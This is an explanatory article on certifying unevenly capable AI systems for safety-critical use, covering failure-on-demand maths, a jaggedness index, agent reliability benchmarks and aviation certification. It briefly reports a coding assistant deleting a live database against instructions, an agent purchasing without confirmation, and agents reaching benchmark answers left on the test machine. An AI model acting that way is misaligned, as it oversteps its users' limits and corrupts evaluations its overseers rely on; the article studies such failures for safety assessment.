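# Certifying the reliability of AI systems with uneven capabilities for safety-critical use

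## What certification claims, and why uneven capabilities trouble it

Certification is the formal judgement that a product is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators certify airliners, medical devices, train controls and reactor shutdown systems before the public has to rely on them. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, defines risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It calls a product safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates in a given context, so a certified product may still do harm. The tolerable level for the same aircraft, for example, may differ between commercial and military use.

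Certifying a system means claiming that a specific version, used within specific limits, fails dangerously no more often than a stated rate. Engineers have spent decades working out what evidence can support such a claim for machinery and conventional software, and where that evidence falls short. The claim is harder to support for systems that learn from data, because many of them do very well on some tasks and fail on others that people find just as easy. A good result on one task is therefore a poor guide to performance on another.

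### The terms of the claim

Suppose a hospital wants a learned model to check drug doses. Each time a doctor enters a prescription, the model receives the order along with the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and either accepts the dose or flags it for a pharmacist. (The hospital and all its figures are invented.)

A *failure* is an output that breaks the stated requirement. If the model must flag every dose above the safe maximum for the patient, then accepting a tenfold overdose of morphine is a failure, even if a nurse catches the error and nobody is harmed. A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an unflagged excessive dose on its way to the ward. Engineers sort failures into *severity classes*, from minor to catastrophic, according to how bad their consequences can be. Missing a morphine overdose, which can kill, is far more severe than raising a needless flag,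 which takes up two minutes of a pharmacist's time. The more severe the possible harm, the less likely it must be. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) takes this principle as the starting point of certification.

How to count failures depends on how the system works. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, distinguish systems that control a dangerous process all the time from systems that act only when something else has gone wrong. A flight controller is measured by its *failure rate*, in failures per hour of operation, and the target for airliners can be around one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A reactor's emergency shutdown system sits idle until it is called on, so the measure is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails on a single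 call. The dose checker is of this second type, and each order counts as one demand.

For the simple case of a fixed program that always gives the same answer to the same input, Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, writes this probability as a sum over all possible demands *x*:

probability of failure on demand = Σ P(*x*) · F(*x*)

P(*x*) is the share of demand *x* in actual use, and these shares together form the *operational profile*. F(*x*) is 1 if the system fails on *x* and 0 if it does not. To find F(*x*), a tester needs a *test oracle*, which decides whether an output is correct. For common drugs, the oracle might be a published dosing table. For unusual cases, it is an expert pharmacist, who will sometimes be wrong, and every mistake becomes part of the measured result.

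In the formula, the probability of failure depends on both the model and its users. Suppose the checker fails on one in 10,000 orders for adults and one in 100 for newborns. In a general hospital where newborns account for 3% of orders, the overall probability is 0.97 × 0.0001 + 0.03 × 0.01, or about four failures in 10,000 orders. In a children's hospital where newborns account for 90% of orders, the same model would fail on about nine in 1,000, more than twenty times as often. Adult and newborn orders are two *task types*, classes of cases that share the features on which the failure rate depends.

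The hospital can respond by restricting the checker to adults. This restriction is part of the *operating limits*, the stated conditions and tasks for which an approval holds. People who work on self-driving cars call these limits the operational design domain. Even within them, the failure probability can change if the mix of cases shifts.

### Wear and design faults

Hardware fails because it wears, as when a valve corrodes or a bearing cracks. Engineers can measure how long a part tends to last by running enough copies of it. Because copies wear out at different times, using two in place of one can make a system much more reliable. Littlewood and Strigini accept this and add that the usual calculations ignore design faults.

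A software design fault is present in every copy from the first day but has no effect until a particular input triggers it. Two copies of the same program will therefore fail together when given the same input. A tester cannot expose the fault by increasing a load, as one might with a steel beam, because, according to Littlewood and Strigini, software fails on specific and non-obvious combinations of events, not from too much of some identifiable stress.

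The number of faults in a system's design is a poor guide to how often the system fails in operation. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure, on average, only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

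A fixed program always fails on the same inputs, but assessors still need probability to describe its reliability because, as Zhao explains, they do not know which inputs trigger a failure or which inputs the program will receive in the future.

Learned models fail in this second way. Their parameters do not wear out, and a dose checker that accepts a certain overdose once will accept it again. Large language models often add some randomness to each answer, so a model may fail on a question once and succeed the next time, but the tendency to fail was there at release. Learned models differ from ordinary software in how faults get in and how hard they are to find. Training adjusts millions or billions of parameters to reduce errors on a set of examples. The National Academies note that it rarely brings those errors to zero, and even zero errors on the examples would guarantee nothing about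 new cases.

This undercuts how engineers usually gain confidence in critical software. Much of that confidence comes from *design assurance*: reviewers check requirements, specifications and code against one another, become confident that faults are rare, and infer that failures will be rare too. Rushby and colleagues call this route indirect because the reviewers never observe a failure rate. A learned dose checker has no line of code specifying the highest safe morphine dose for a 900-gram infant, so reviewers cannot check that limit by reading the code. Inspecting the training data is of limited help. Inputs from cameras and similar sensors have so many dimensions that each lies far from every other, and engineers struggle to say which new cases the training data cover.

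Certification must then rely more on measured performance, which is still far below what safety-critical use requires. The National Academies compare a 5% error rate, which is excellent on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet, with the failure rates below one in a billion that the strictest software standards expect. The comparison is loose, because errors per image and failures per hour are different measures and not every misread image leads to an accident, but no reasonable conversion closes a gap of that size.

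### Uneven capability profiles

A system has an *uneven*, or *jagged*, *capability profile* when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they match a one-year-old at perception and movement. The term "jagged" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who described a "jagged technological frontier". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy posted the phrase "jagged intelligence" in July 2024, as O'Toole records in *Phrase* (2026).

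People also have strengths and weaknesses, but according to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, one skill often predicts similar skills in people and does not in current AI systems. Licensing exams rely on this link between human skills. A pharmacist who can work out a dose for a newborn on dialysis, for example, can almost certainly handle paracetamol for an adult. Competent adults also tend to notice their weak spots and make up for them, according to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), which argues that human intuitions about how AI behaviour carries over from task to task are badly wrong. AI output gives users little help in spotting a system's weaknesses. In the account of the Dell'Acqua experiment in Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), professionals have no obvious signal of which side of the AI's capability frontier a task is on.

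An average score hides this unevenness and can make a system look more reliable than it is. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) compares a system's knowledge to the pylons of a bridge, with errors growing in the gaps between them. If the spans alternate between 2 metres and 8 metres, their average length is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends only a fifth of the distance on short spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons halves every gap, but the walker still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans. In this picture, a better system makes fewer errors, but they are just as unevenly spread. Gans's result assumes that users' tasks fall evenly along the bridge. A hospital would do better than Gans's model predicts if its orders cluster around the pylons, and worse if they cluster in the gaps.

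A small laboratory experiment shows that a low average error can hide large errors on particular inputs. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), researchers trained networks on an artificial task with known rules, so they could compare each prediction with the correct probabilities. On naturally occurring inputs, the average discrepancy was below 0.0003 bits, less than a thirtieth of the threshold the researchers had set. On sequences they constructed deliberately, the predicted probabilities of some outcomes were wrong by about 25 percentage points. The average could stay so low only because such sequences make up very little of the natural data. That is reassuring if all errors are equally harmful, but much less so if one of the rare sequences represents a lethal order.

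### Three requirements of a reliability claim

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means something only if it comes with a definition of failure, a specified operational envelope and documented evidence. In their view, average benchmark accuracy measures capability but does not establish reliability.

Pan and colleagues' definition of failure includes unacceptable conduct, such as a privacy breach on the way to a correct answer. They count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and passes the case to a person, a form of *abstention*. That seems right for a dose checker, up to a point. A checker that sent every order to the pharmacist would never miss an overdose but would be useless, so the hospital also needs to limit how often the checker may abstain.

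The envelope covers the intended users, the kinds of input and how often they occur, the surrounding software, expected changes over time and any hostile conditions. It includes both the operating limits and the operational profile.

Evidence comes from tests before release and monitoring afterwards, and it applies only to the exact configuration that produced it. If the supplier changes the model, the prompt or a connected tool, Pan and colleagues want the change documented and the affected parts tested again. The evidence must also be strong enough for the level claimed, and a favourable estimate alone is not enough. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a customer-support system must keep serious failures below 2.5% of conversations. Testing puts the rate at 1.8%, but the upper 95% confidence bound, which allows for chance variation in the sample, is 2.9%. Because this bound exceeds the limit,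 the evidence does not support accepting the system, although the true rate may well be low enough.

A complete claim for the dose checker might state with 95% confidence that version 3.2, with its prompt and dosing tables frozen, accepts a potentially lethal overdose in fewer than one in 100,000 orders for adult inpatients, if the mix of orders matches the one recorded last year. The developer would set out the argument and evidence for this claim in a *safety case*, a structured document that regulators in many industries already expect.

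### Four assumptions about the untested cases

No test campaign covers every order the checker will receive, so the developer has to make assumptions about the untested orders to support the claim. Uneven capabilities make four common assumptions harder to justify.

One condition is that the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in operation, which Littlewood and Strigini require for any prediction from test data. If a system failed at about the same rate on every kind of input, a somewhat wrong mix of test cases would barely affect the estimated failure probability. With the invented figures above, however, a change in the share of newborns altered that probability more than twentyfold.

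Developers also tend to assume that a system that handles hard cases will handle easy ones. They have good reason to test difficult orders, where they expect to find faults, and Zhao places most hard benchmarks closer to this search for faults than to a measurement of reliability. Success on specialist cases is sound enough evidence that a pharmacist can handle routine ones, but a system with uneven capabilities may still fail on the routine orders that nobody thought worth testing.

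*Tail failures* are too rare to show up in an ordinary test but harmful enough to decide whether a system is acceptable. Assessors may estimate their frequency from the smaller errors that the test does reveal, assuming that rare failures continue the pattern of common ones. This is reasonable when the serious failure is a larger version of the ordinary one, as a great flood is of a high river. But a design fault triggered only by one unusual combination of drug, weight and unit of measurement may not follow that pattern.

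The remaining assumption is that failures are independent, meaning that one failure does not make another more likely. Simple test statistics depend on this, and Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials. The value of a second check also depends on it, because a second check adds little if it misses the same orders as the first. An uneven system is likely to fail in clusters because its errors are concentrated in particular task types. A checker that mishandles doses based on a patient's weight in grams could pass every test on adult wards and then miss several overdoses in one night on the neonatal unit.

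## How uneven current AI systems are

Researchers measure unevenness in two main ways. Some compare a system's scores on different tasks with people's scores on the same tasks. Others give a system the same task several times, or word it in several ways, and check whether the result changes. Both methods reveal large differences, but neither provides the failure rate that the hospital would need in order to approve its dose checker.

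### An index of jaggedness

A score of 41% on a puzzle test and a score of 13 out of 15 on a mathematics exam are hard to compare, because one test may be much harder than the other. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, put such scores on a common scale by measuring how far a model is from the human average. For each task they calculate a z-score:

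*z* = (model's score − human mean) / human standard deviation

A z-score of +1 means the model is one standard deviation above the average person, ahead of about 84% of people if human scores follow a bell curve. On some tasks a model may be so far ahead that its z-score would outweigh all the others. The method therefore clips scores at a limit, for example 3, so that anything above +3 counts as +3 and anything below −3 counts as −3.

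The clipped scores for all the tasks form the model's *jaggedness profile*. The *jaggedness index*, *J*, is their standard deviation, where *N* is the number of tasks and *z̄* is the average of the clipped scores:

*J* = √[ (1/*N*) Σ (*zᵢ* − *z̄*)² ]

An index of 0 means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a system that performs equally badly on all of them has a perfect index of 0.

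Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 (*z* = +1.99) | 14.25 (*z* = +2.29) |
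| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% | 22.8 points | 41% (*z* = −1.02) | 75% (*z* = +0.47) |
| Jaggedness index | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between the two z-scores. It fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved much more on the puzzles than on the mathematics.

Morris and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and do not endorse the two benchmarks. They are right to be cautious, because the index depends heavily on who is chosen for comparison. The AIME average comes from competition entrants, whom Morris and colleagues treat as experts, while the puzzle average comes from a more general group. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were compared with ordinary adults in mathematics, its score would probably reach the limit of +3, and its index would rise to about 2 without any change in the model.

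Newer models have come close to a perfect score on ARC-AGI-1. Perfect scores on both tests would give z-scores of +2.50 and +1.57, and an index of 0.47. The remaining "jaggedness" would come entirely from the spread of human scores.

A regulator would worry more that the index reveals little about the worst task type. Suppose the hospital tests its checker on 20 types of order. The checker is one standard deviation better than pharmacists on 19 of them and three standard deviations worse on orders for newborns. Its index would be 0.87, which would make it slightly smoother than Gemini 3 Pro in the example. The profile would at least show the problem with newborns, but clipping would hide its size if the true z-score were −10.

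The profile and the index cover only the tasks that someone chose to include. Morris and colleagues discuss several possible lists of tasks: ten to twenty broad categories from psychologists' theories of cognitive ability, 232 work activities from a US government database, and about 14,000 skills from a European one. A short list is easy to read but can hide a weakness within a category. For example, a single entry for "checking medication" would average the results for adults and newborns. Testing a system on all 14,000 skills is impractical.

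### Repeating the same task

An *agent* is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a booking database, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, 2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026.

The team used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team kept only the remaining 26. Much of Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent unreliability on the original set came from these errors. It scored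 52.8% on that set and 71.8% on the verified one, according to Princeton's *Provider* page for Google.

Each agent attempted each task five times. If *p* is the share of attempts that succeeded, the *outcome consistency* for that task is (2*p* − 1)², and the team averages this over all tasks. Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. A high score means the results are repeatable, whether or not they are correct. In the GAIA results on Princeton's *Benchmark* page, the least accurate agent, which was right 12.9% of the time, and the most accurate, Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 79.2%, both have an outcome consistency of 0.84.

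GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of only 0.60 on GAIA. Since any task with mixed results must score 0.36 or 0.04, the agent must have succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for between 42% and 63% of the questions. The team had turned off the models' deliberate randomness where the settings allowed it, but small rounding differences and the load on the server can still change an answer. One passed test is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a fixed program. In the formula for the probability of failure on demand, F(*x*) becomes a probability instead of just 0 or 1.

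Even so, GPT-5.5's failures were very unevenly spread within this single benchmark. It answered 62.8% of the questions correctly. If it had had a 62.8% chance on every question, its outcome consistency would have been about 0.25. Its actual consistency was much higher because it nearly always succeeded on some questions and nearly always failed on others. For certification, this is better than random failure at the same rate, because if developers can identify the questions it tends to fail, they can exclude them through the operating limits.

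The results also varied between benchmarks. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists an overall consistency of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on the airline tasks. This broader score also covers the agent's choice of actions and its use of computing resources. Across models, agents tended to take similar actions from run to run but in a different order, which would make their work harder to audit.

Figures from an earlier preprint of the study are no longer usable. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the original formula gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The team also found that agents could access some of the GAIA answers in a file on the test machine or on public websites. The final version corrects the formula and blocks access to those answers.

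### Reworded tasks and stated confidence

A doctor may write 0.5 milligrams where a colleague writes 500 micrograms, and the checker should treat the two orders alike. Rabanser and colleagues measure this as *prompt robustness*. They had a language model rewrite each task in five ways, keeping its meaning but using the kinds of typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. They then divided the agent's accuracy on the rewritten tasks by its accuracy on the originals and capped the result at 1.

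On GAIA, the results ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. The agent with the best overall reliability score scored only 0.77, meaning that rewording the questions cut its accuracy from 68.5% to about 53%. The effect was smaller for most of the leading models on the airline tasks. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a slight misreading does less damage there than in an open web search because fewer actions are possible.

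Agents seemed to cope much better with faulty tools. When the team made one in five calls to outside software fail, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy on GAIA. But the test was mild, because the published procedure allows up to three retries with a rising chance of recovery, so only about 2% of calls would end in a lasting fault. Rabanser and colleagues say that their tests cover a limited part of what goes wrong in real use.

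The team also asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. *Calibration* measures whether these ratings match the agent's success rate. For example, a well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 means the ratings distinguish successes from failures no better than chance.

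The hospital needs the checker's confidence ratings to be calibrated and to distinguish the orders it gets right from those it gets wrong. If the checker reports 70% confidence on every order and is right on 70% of them, it is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help the pharmacist decide which orders to check.

Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA has not. Between Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months apart, accuracy on GAIA rose from 46.7% to 79.2% and calibration from 0.63 to 0.79, but discrimination fell from 0.77 to 0.57. The newer model's confidence is closer to its real success rate, yet it barely separates right answers from wrong ones. On the airline tasks, discrimination has generally improved, but for most models, dropping the least confident answers still worked no better than dropping answers at random. Only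 Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gained a little from dropping them. This is a serious weakness if a system's safety depends on the model abstaining when its confidence is low.

### Why safety stays out of the average

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and predictability into one reliability score but report safety separately. They point out that an agent may behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%, which high marks on the other measures would hide if the combined score included safety. They therefore want any decline in safety to count as a breach of a fixed limit, regardless of gains on other measures.

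The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. A violation is a breach of a set rule, such as changing a booking without permission, and its severity is rated 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The newest models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

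This separate score still has some of the problem it was meant to avoid. An agent that commits the most severe kind of violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a mild violation in 4% of tasks. A hospital would need to know the rate of the most severe violations separately, and five runs of 26 airline tasks are far too few to estimate it. A language model judged the violations, and it may have missed some or flagged harmless behaviour.

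Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and several others. Their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of the work that agents do, and they tested each with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. Other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. Turning off randomness may also have made the agents look more reliable than they would be in ordinary use.

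They also say that their metrics are not failure rates in the engineering sense. A general-purpose agent has no agreed definition of failure, no fixed operational profile and no settled operating conditions. A checker that handles only adult drug orders could have all three, which is a good reason to approve narrow systems before general ones.

### Routine work and longer tasks

Strong models also fail at ordinary office work. Toloka, a company that sells data for training AI, tested 18 models on routine business tasks for *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*. The best, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, completed 52% of the tasks on all five attempts. On the most generous scoring, it reached about 60%. Toloka designed the benchmark and has a commercial interest in showing that models need better data, so the exact scores deserve some suspicion.

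The gap between the two figures shows that GPT-5.5's failures are concentrated in certain tasks, as with the GAIA questions. If it had a 60% chance of success on every task, it would complete only about 8% of them five times in a row.

Failures in actual use are harder to count. Rabanser and colleagues describe how Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's live database in 2025 despite instructions not to, and how OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. They argue that their metrics could have exposed such weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they argued it in hindsight and did not test the systems involved. Individual incidents aren't enough to calculate a failure rate, since nobody reports how many similar tasks went well. None of this evidence comes from clinical work, so the hospital can't use it to estimate how often a dose checker would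 fail.

Reliability also depends on the length of the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. It then reports an agent's *time horizons*, the task lengths at which the agent succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. The 80% horizon is necessarily shorter, and a simple model shows how quickly the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises. Suppose an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks and is equally likely to go wrong in any minute of work. To succeed 80% of the time, it must be limited to tasks of no more than 19 minutes. For 99% the limit is 52 seconds, and for 99.999%, or one failure in 100,000 tasks, it is about a twentieth of a second.

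An uneven agent may do even worse than this model predicts. If it can't handle one type of task that makes up 1% of its work, its success rate can't exceed 99%, however short the tasks are. METR's stricter bar still allows one failure in five, which is 20,000 times the rate of one in 100,000 in the example claim for the dose checker. The comparison is rough because checking a dose is much simpler than the long tasks that agents attempt, but it shows how little a time horizon can contribute to a safety claim.

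### Whether unevenness shrinks as capability grows

Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they concede that it may be limited to one stage of development and that a sufficiently advanced system could learn to remove its own weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues consider a similar objection to their work, that a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. They accept this in the limit, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they think current systems are too far from that limit for it to help.

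The data partly support the optimists. The jaggedness index fell between the two Gemini models. On GAIA, the three agents with accuracy above 70% all had an outcome consistency of 0.83 or 0.84, while the eight agents with accuracy between 30% and 65% ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. If accuracy keeps rising, the maximum possible inconsistency will keep shrinking.

But accuracy alone does not determine reliability. The agent that answered 68.5% of the GAIA questions correctly had an outcome consistency of 0.84, while GPT-5.5, which answered 62.8% correctly, had a consistency of 0.60. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The fall in discrimination from one Flash model to the other came with a large gain in accuracy. Over the two years of releases, overall reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

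The falling jaggedness index is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ARC-AGI-1 is a popular test of a well-known weakness that developers had every reason to work on. Morris and colleagues suggest that training a model towards specific goals may even make its profile more jagged. Weaknesses that no popular benchmark covers may well improve more slowly, and regulators are least likely to hear about them.

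A system can also become much safer while staying just as uneven, as Gans's model of gaps in knowledge predicts. Suppose a new version of the dose checker fails a tenth as often on every task type, so that its failure rate falls from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 for adults and from one in 100 to one in 1,000 for newborns. If the hospital's target is one in 100,000 for every patient, the new version meets it for adults, but its failure rate for newborns is still a hundred times too high.

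## How aviation sets a failure target and shows that it is met

The hospital chose its own limit of one missed overdose in 100,000 orders, but for aircraft, regulators set the permitted probability of a failure according to the harm it could do. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in the European Union. Both apply rule 25.1309 to the systems of large aircraft. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes one accepted way to comply, using severity classes and probabilities that match EASA's.

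### From severity to a permitted probability

Engineers begin with a *functional hazard assessment*. They list the aircraft's functions and work out what would happen if each one stopped or went wrong in different phases of flight and weather. They call each breakdown a *failure condition* and assign it a severity class.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Permitted average probability per flight hour |
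|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | about 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ |

Sassofia (2021), an aviation training company, gives examples from the European rules. Losing all information about the aircraft's pitch and bank is classed as catastrophic, while a faulty altitude display is classed as hazardous. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor failures. The probability limits are orders of magnitude, and for the two most severe classes the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit.

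The limit of 10⁻⁹ goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one in a million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. Systems on the new aircraft should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident in ten million hours. The regulators later assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that limit, or one in a billion flight hours.

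The figure therefore rests on two rough estimates and a round number. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but does not treat it as a goal for the accident rate. If all the aircraft of one type fly a total of 100 million hours, a failure with this probability has about a 10% chance of happening at least once.

An average over whole flights could hide a short period of high risk, so the FAA restricts how manufacturers calculate the average. Suppose a fault can occur only during landing, with a probability of 10⁻⁸ per landing. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, the probability would be 10⁻⁹ per hour, which meets the limit for catastrophic failures. The FAA instead tells the manufacturer to divide the probability per flight by one hour, which gives 10⁻⁸ per hour, ten times the limit. Manufacturers must also usually assume that the aircraft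 will encounter any condition it is designed for, such as flying in cloud. For some rarer conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that manufacturers may use, such as one in 100 per flight hour for icing from unusually large supercooled drops.

A hospital that followed the same principle would have to meet its target on orders for newborns alone, however few there were. Aviation can work this way because engineers usually know which conditions matter to a system, but a learned model may fail under a condition that nobody thought to list.

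### A small fault tree

Once engineers have a target for the whole failure condition, they divide it among the components. A *fault tree* traces the failure condition down to the component failures that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of these failures where several must happen together, provided they are independent, and add the probabilities where any one failure is enough.

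Take the loss of all attitude information, with its limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Suppose the main display system fails once in a million hours and a standby instrument takes over. (The component figures are invented.) The standby fails once in 100,000 hours, and nobody notices until a mechanic tests it. If mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it is already dead when the pilots need it is at most 100 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 1,000. The probability of losing both is then:

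10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The design just meets the target. Engineers can run the calculation backwards to set requirements for each component. If the supplier of the main display can promise no better than one failure in 100,000 hours, the chance that the standby is dead must be no more than one in 10,000, so mechanics would have to test it every ten hours.

Meeting the target for total failure probability is not enough. With a few narrow exceptions, the FAA does not allow any single failure, however improbable, to cause a catastrophe. It also sets limits for pairs of failures in which one can stay hidden for more than one flight. The hidden failure should be present no more than one time in 1,000, and the other failure should happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours. In the FAA's worked example, seven combinations of failures add up to about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour,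 which is within the target. The design still fails because three of the combinations break the limits for pairs. One of these relies on a component that can stay broken for 1,000 hours, and its chance of being broken is four in 1,000, above the limit of one in 1,000.

These limits protect against mistakes in the numbers. Component failure rates come from service records and laboratory estimates, which the FAA says are seldom precise. The larger danger is that the failures are not independent. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If the main display and the standby run the same program, one design fault could blank both at once. The factor of one in 1,000 would then disappear from the calculation, and the design would break the rule on single failures.

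### Software receives a level, not a failure rate

A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour means one failure in a billion hours on average, or about 114,000 years, so engineers do not test flight software to that rate. The FAA applies its probabilities only to failures that engineers can control statistically, such as those of worn components. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it accepts development assurance (also called design assurance) and asks for more of it where a failure could do more harm.

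The accepted standard for airborne software is DO-178C, published by the American standards body RTCA. It has five levels, from Level A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to Level E, for software with no effect on safety. Developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 26 at Level D, and none at Level E. None of the objectives is a failure rate, and RTCA states in the standard that a software level does not imply one. The one-in-a-billion rate that the National Academies attribute to the strictest software standards is therefore a target for the whole system.

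Much of the work is linking requirements to code. Developers write requirements for the software, refine them until a programmer can implement each one, and record which lines of code implement which requirement. Reviewers can also use this record, called *traceability*, to find the requirement that any line of code serves.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and then measure *structural coverage*, the share of the code that those tests ran. Suppose a program raises the spoilers on landing if the wheels are carrying weight and either the wheels are spinning or the pilot has selected reverse thrust. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make each decision come out both true and false. At Level A, they must also include, for each of the three conditions, a pair of tests in which changing that condition alone changes the result. Four well-chosen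 tests out of the eight possible combinations are enough. If the tests leave some code unrun, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

Together, these checks give good reason to believe that a program meets its requirements and does little else, but they don't show that the requirements are right. A flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX behaved as specified, but it relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, the function repeatedly pushed the nose down, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. Congress passed a law on certification in 2020, and the FAA's 2024 guidance accordingly puts more weight on documenting failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

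### Why the same checks show little about trained weights

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's code the tests run, but the behaviour that matters in a neural network depends on its trained weights. The code that runs the network is short. It multiplies inputs by weights, adds the results, applies a simple function and repeats, so a handful of images can exercise all of it. If someone replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the same images would produce practically the same coverage score, although the network would no longer recognise anything.

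Traceability also fails for neural networks. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers must trace each software function to a documented requirement. A developer can write the requirement "detect any light aircraft within three kilometres", but cannot break it down into requirements for individual weights, because each weight contributes to many different detections. A reviewer who finds a weight of 0.37 cannot tell whether it should have been 0.38. In a conference paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that it may be difficult to fully describe such systems' behaviour by refining requirements step by step.

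DO-178C can still expose a faulty multiplication routine or a memory error that corrupts the network's weights, but it can't show whether a correctly executed network will recognise the next aircraft.

### Learning assurance

EASA's answer is *learning assurance*, a counterpart of design assurance for trained models. It developed the idea in a study with the Swiss start-up Daedalean, according to Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft*. The aim is to shift effort from the code to the data and training. EASA says the main challenge is to guarantee that training on sampled data "can generalize with an adequate performance on unseen operational data" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021).

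The developer of a camera system that detects other aircraft first states its operating limits, such as the range of light, weather, distance and types of aircraft in which it must work. The developer uses these limits to set requirements for what the images must show, how accurate their labels must be, and how closely the mix of images must resemble actual flights. The developer then divides the images into separate sets for training the model, adjusting it and final verification. An image that appears in both the training and verification sets would make the model look better than it is.

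The data must cover the operating limits, which can require a very large number of images. If the developer describes each image by five factors and divides each factor into five bands, there are 3,125 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses fewer than one aircraft in 100 in every combination, the developer would need about 300 independent images of each combination, with no misses, or nearly a million images in all. Many combinations, such as a distant glider at dusk in light rain, would be hard to find.

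Even this data set covers only the factors that someone chose. A detector with an uneven capability profile might miss white aircraft above snow. If the developer never listed ground colour as a factor, every cell of the table could pass while this weakness remained. Learning assurance makes the chosen factors explicit so that an assessor can challenge them, but it does not identify the factors that the developer missed.

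The first evidence that a model generalises comes from comparing its errors on the training images with its errors on images it has not seen. A small gap suggests that the model has not simply memorised its examples. Mathematical bounds on this gap are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. The comparison is also an average, so it can hide poor performance on one type of task.

Developers also verify the trained model's *robustness*, its ability to keep working when noise, blur or a small change in lighting alters the input. They must then check the version that will fly, because they often store the weights with fewer digits to fit an aircraft's computer, and this can change some of the outputs.

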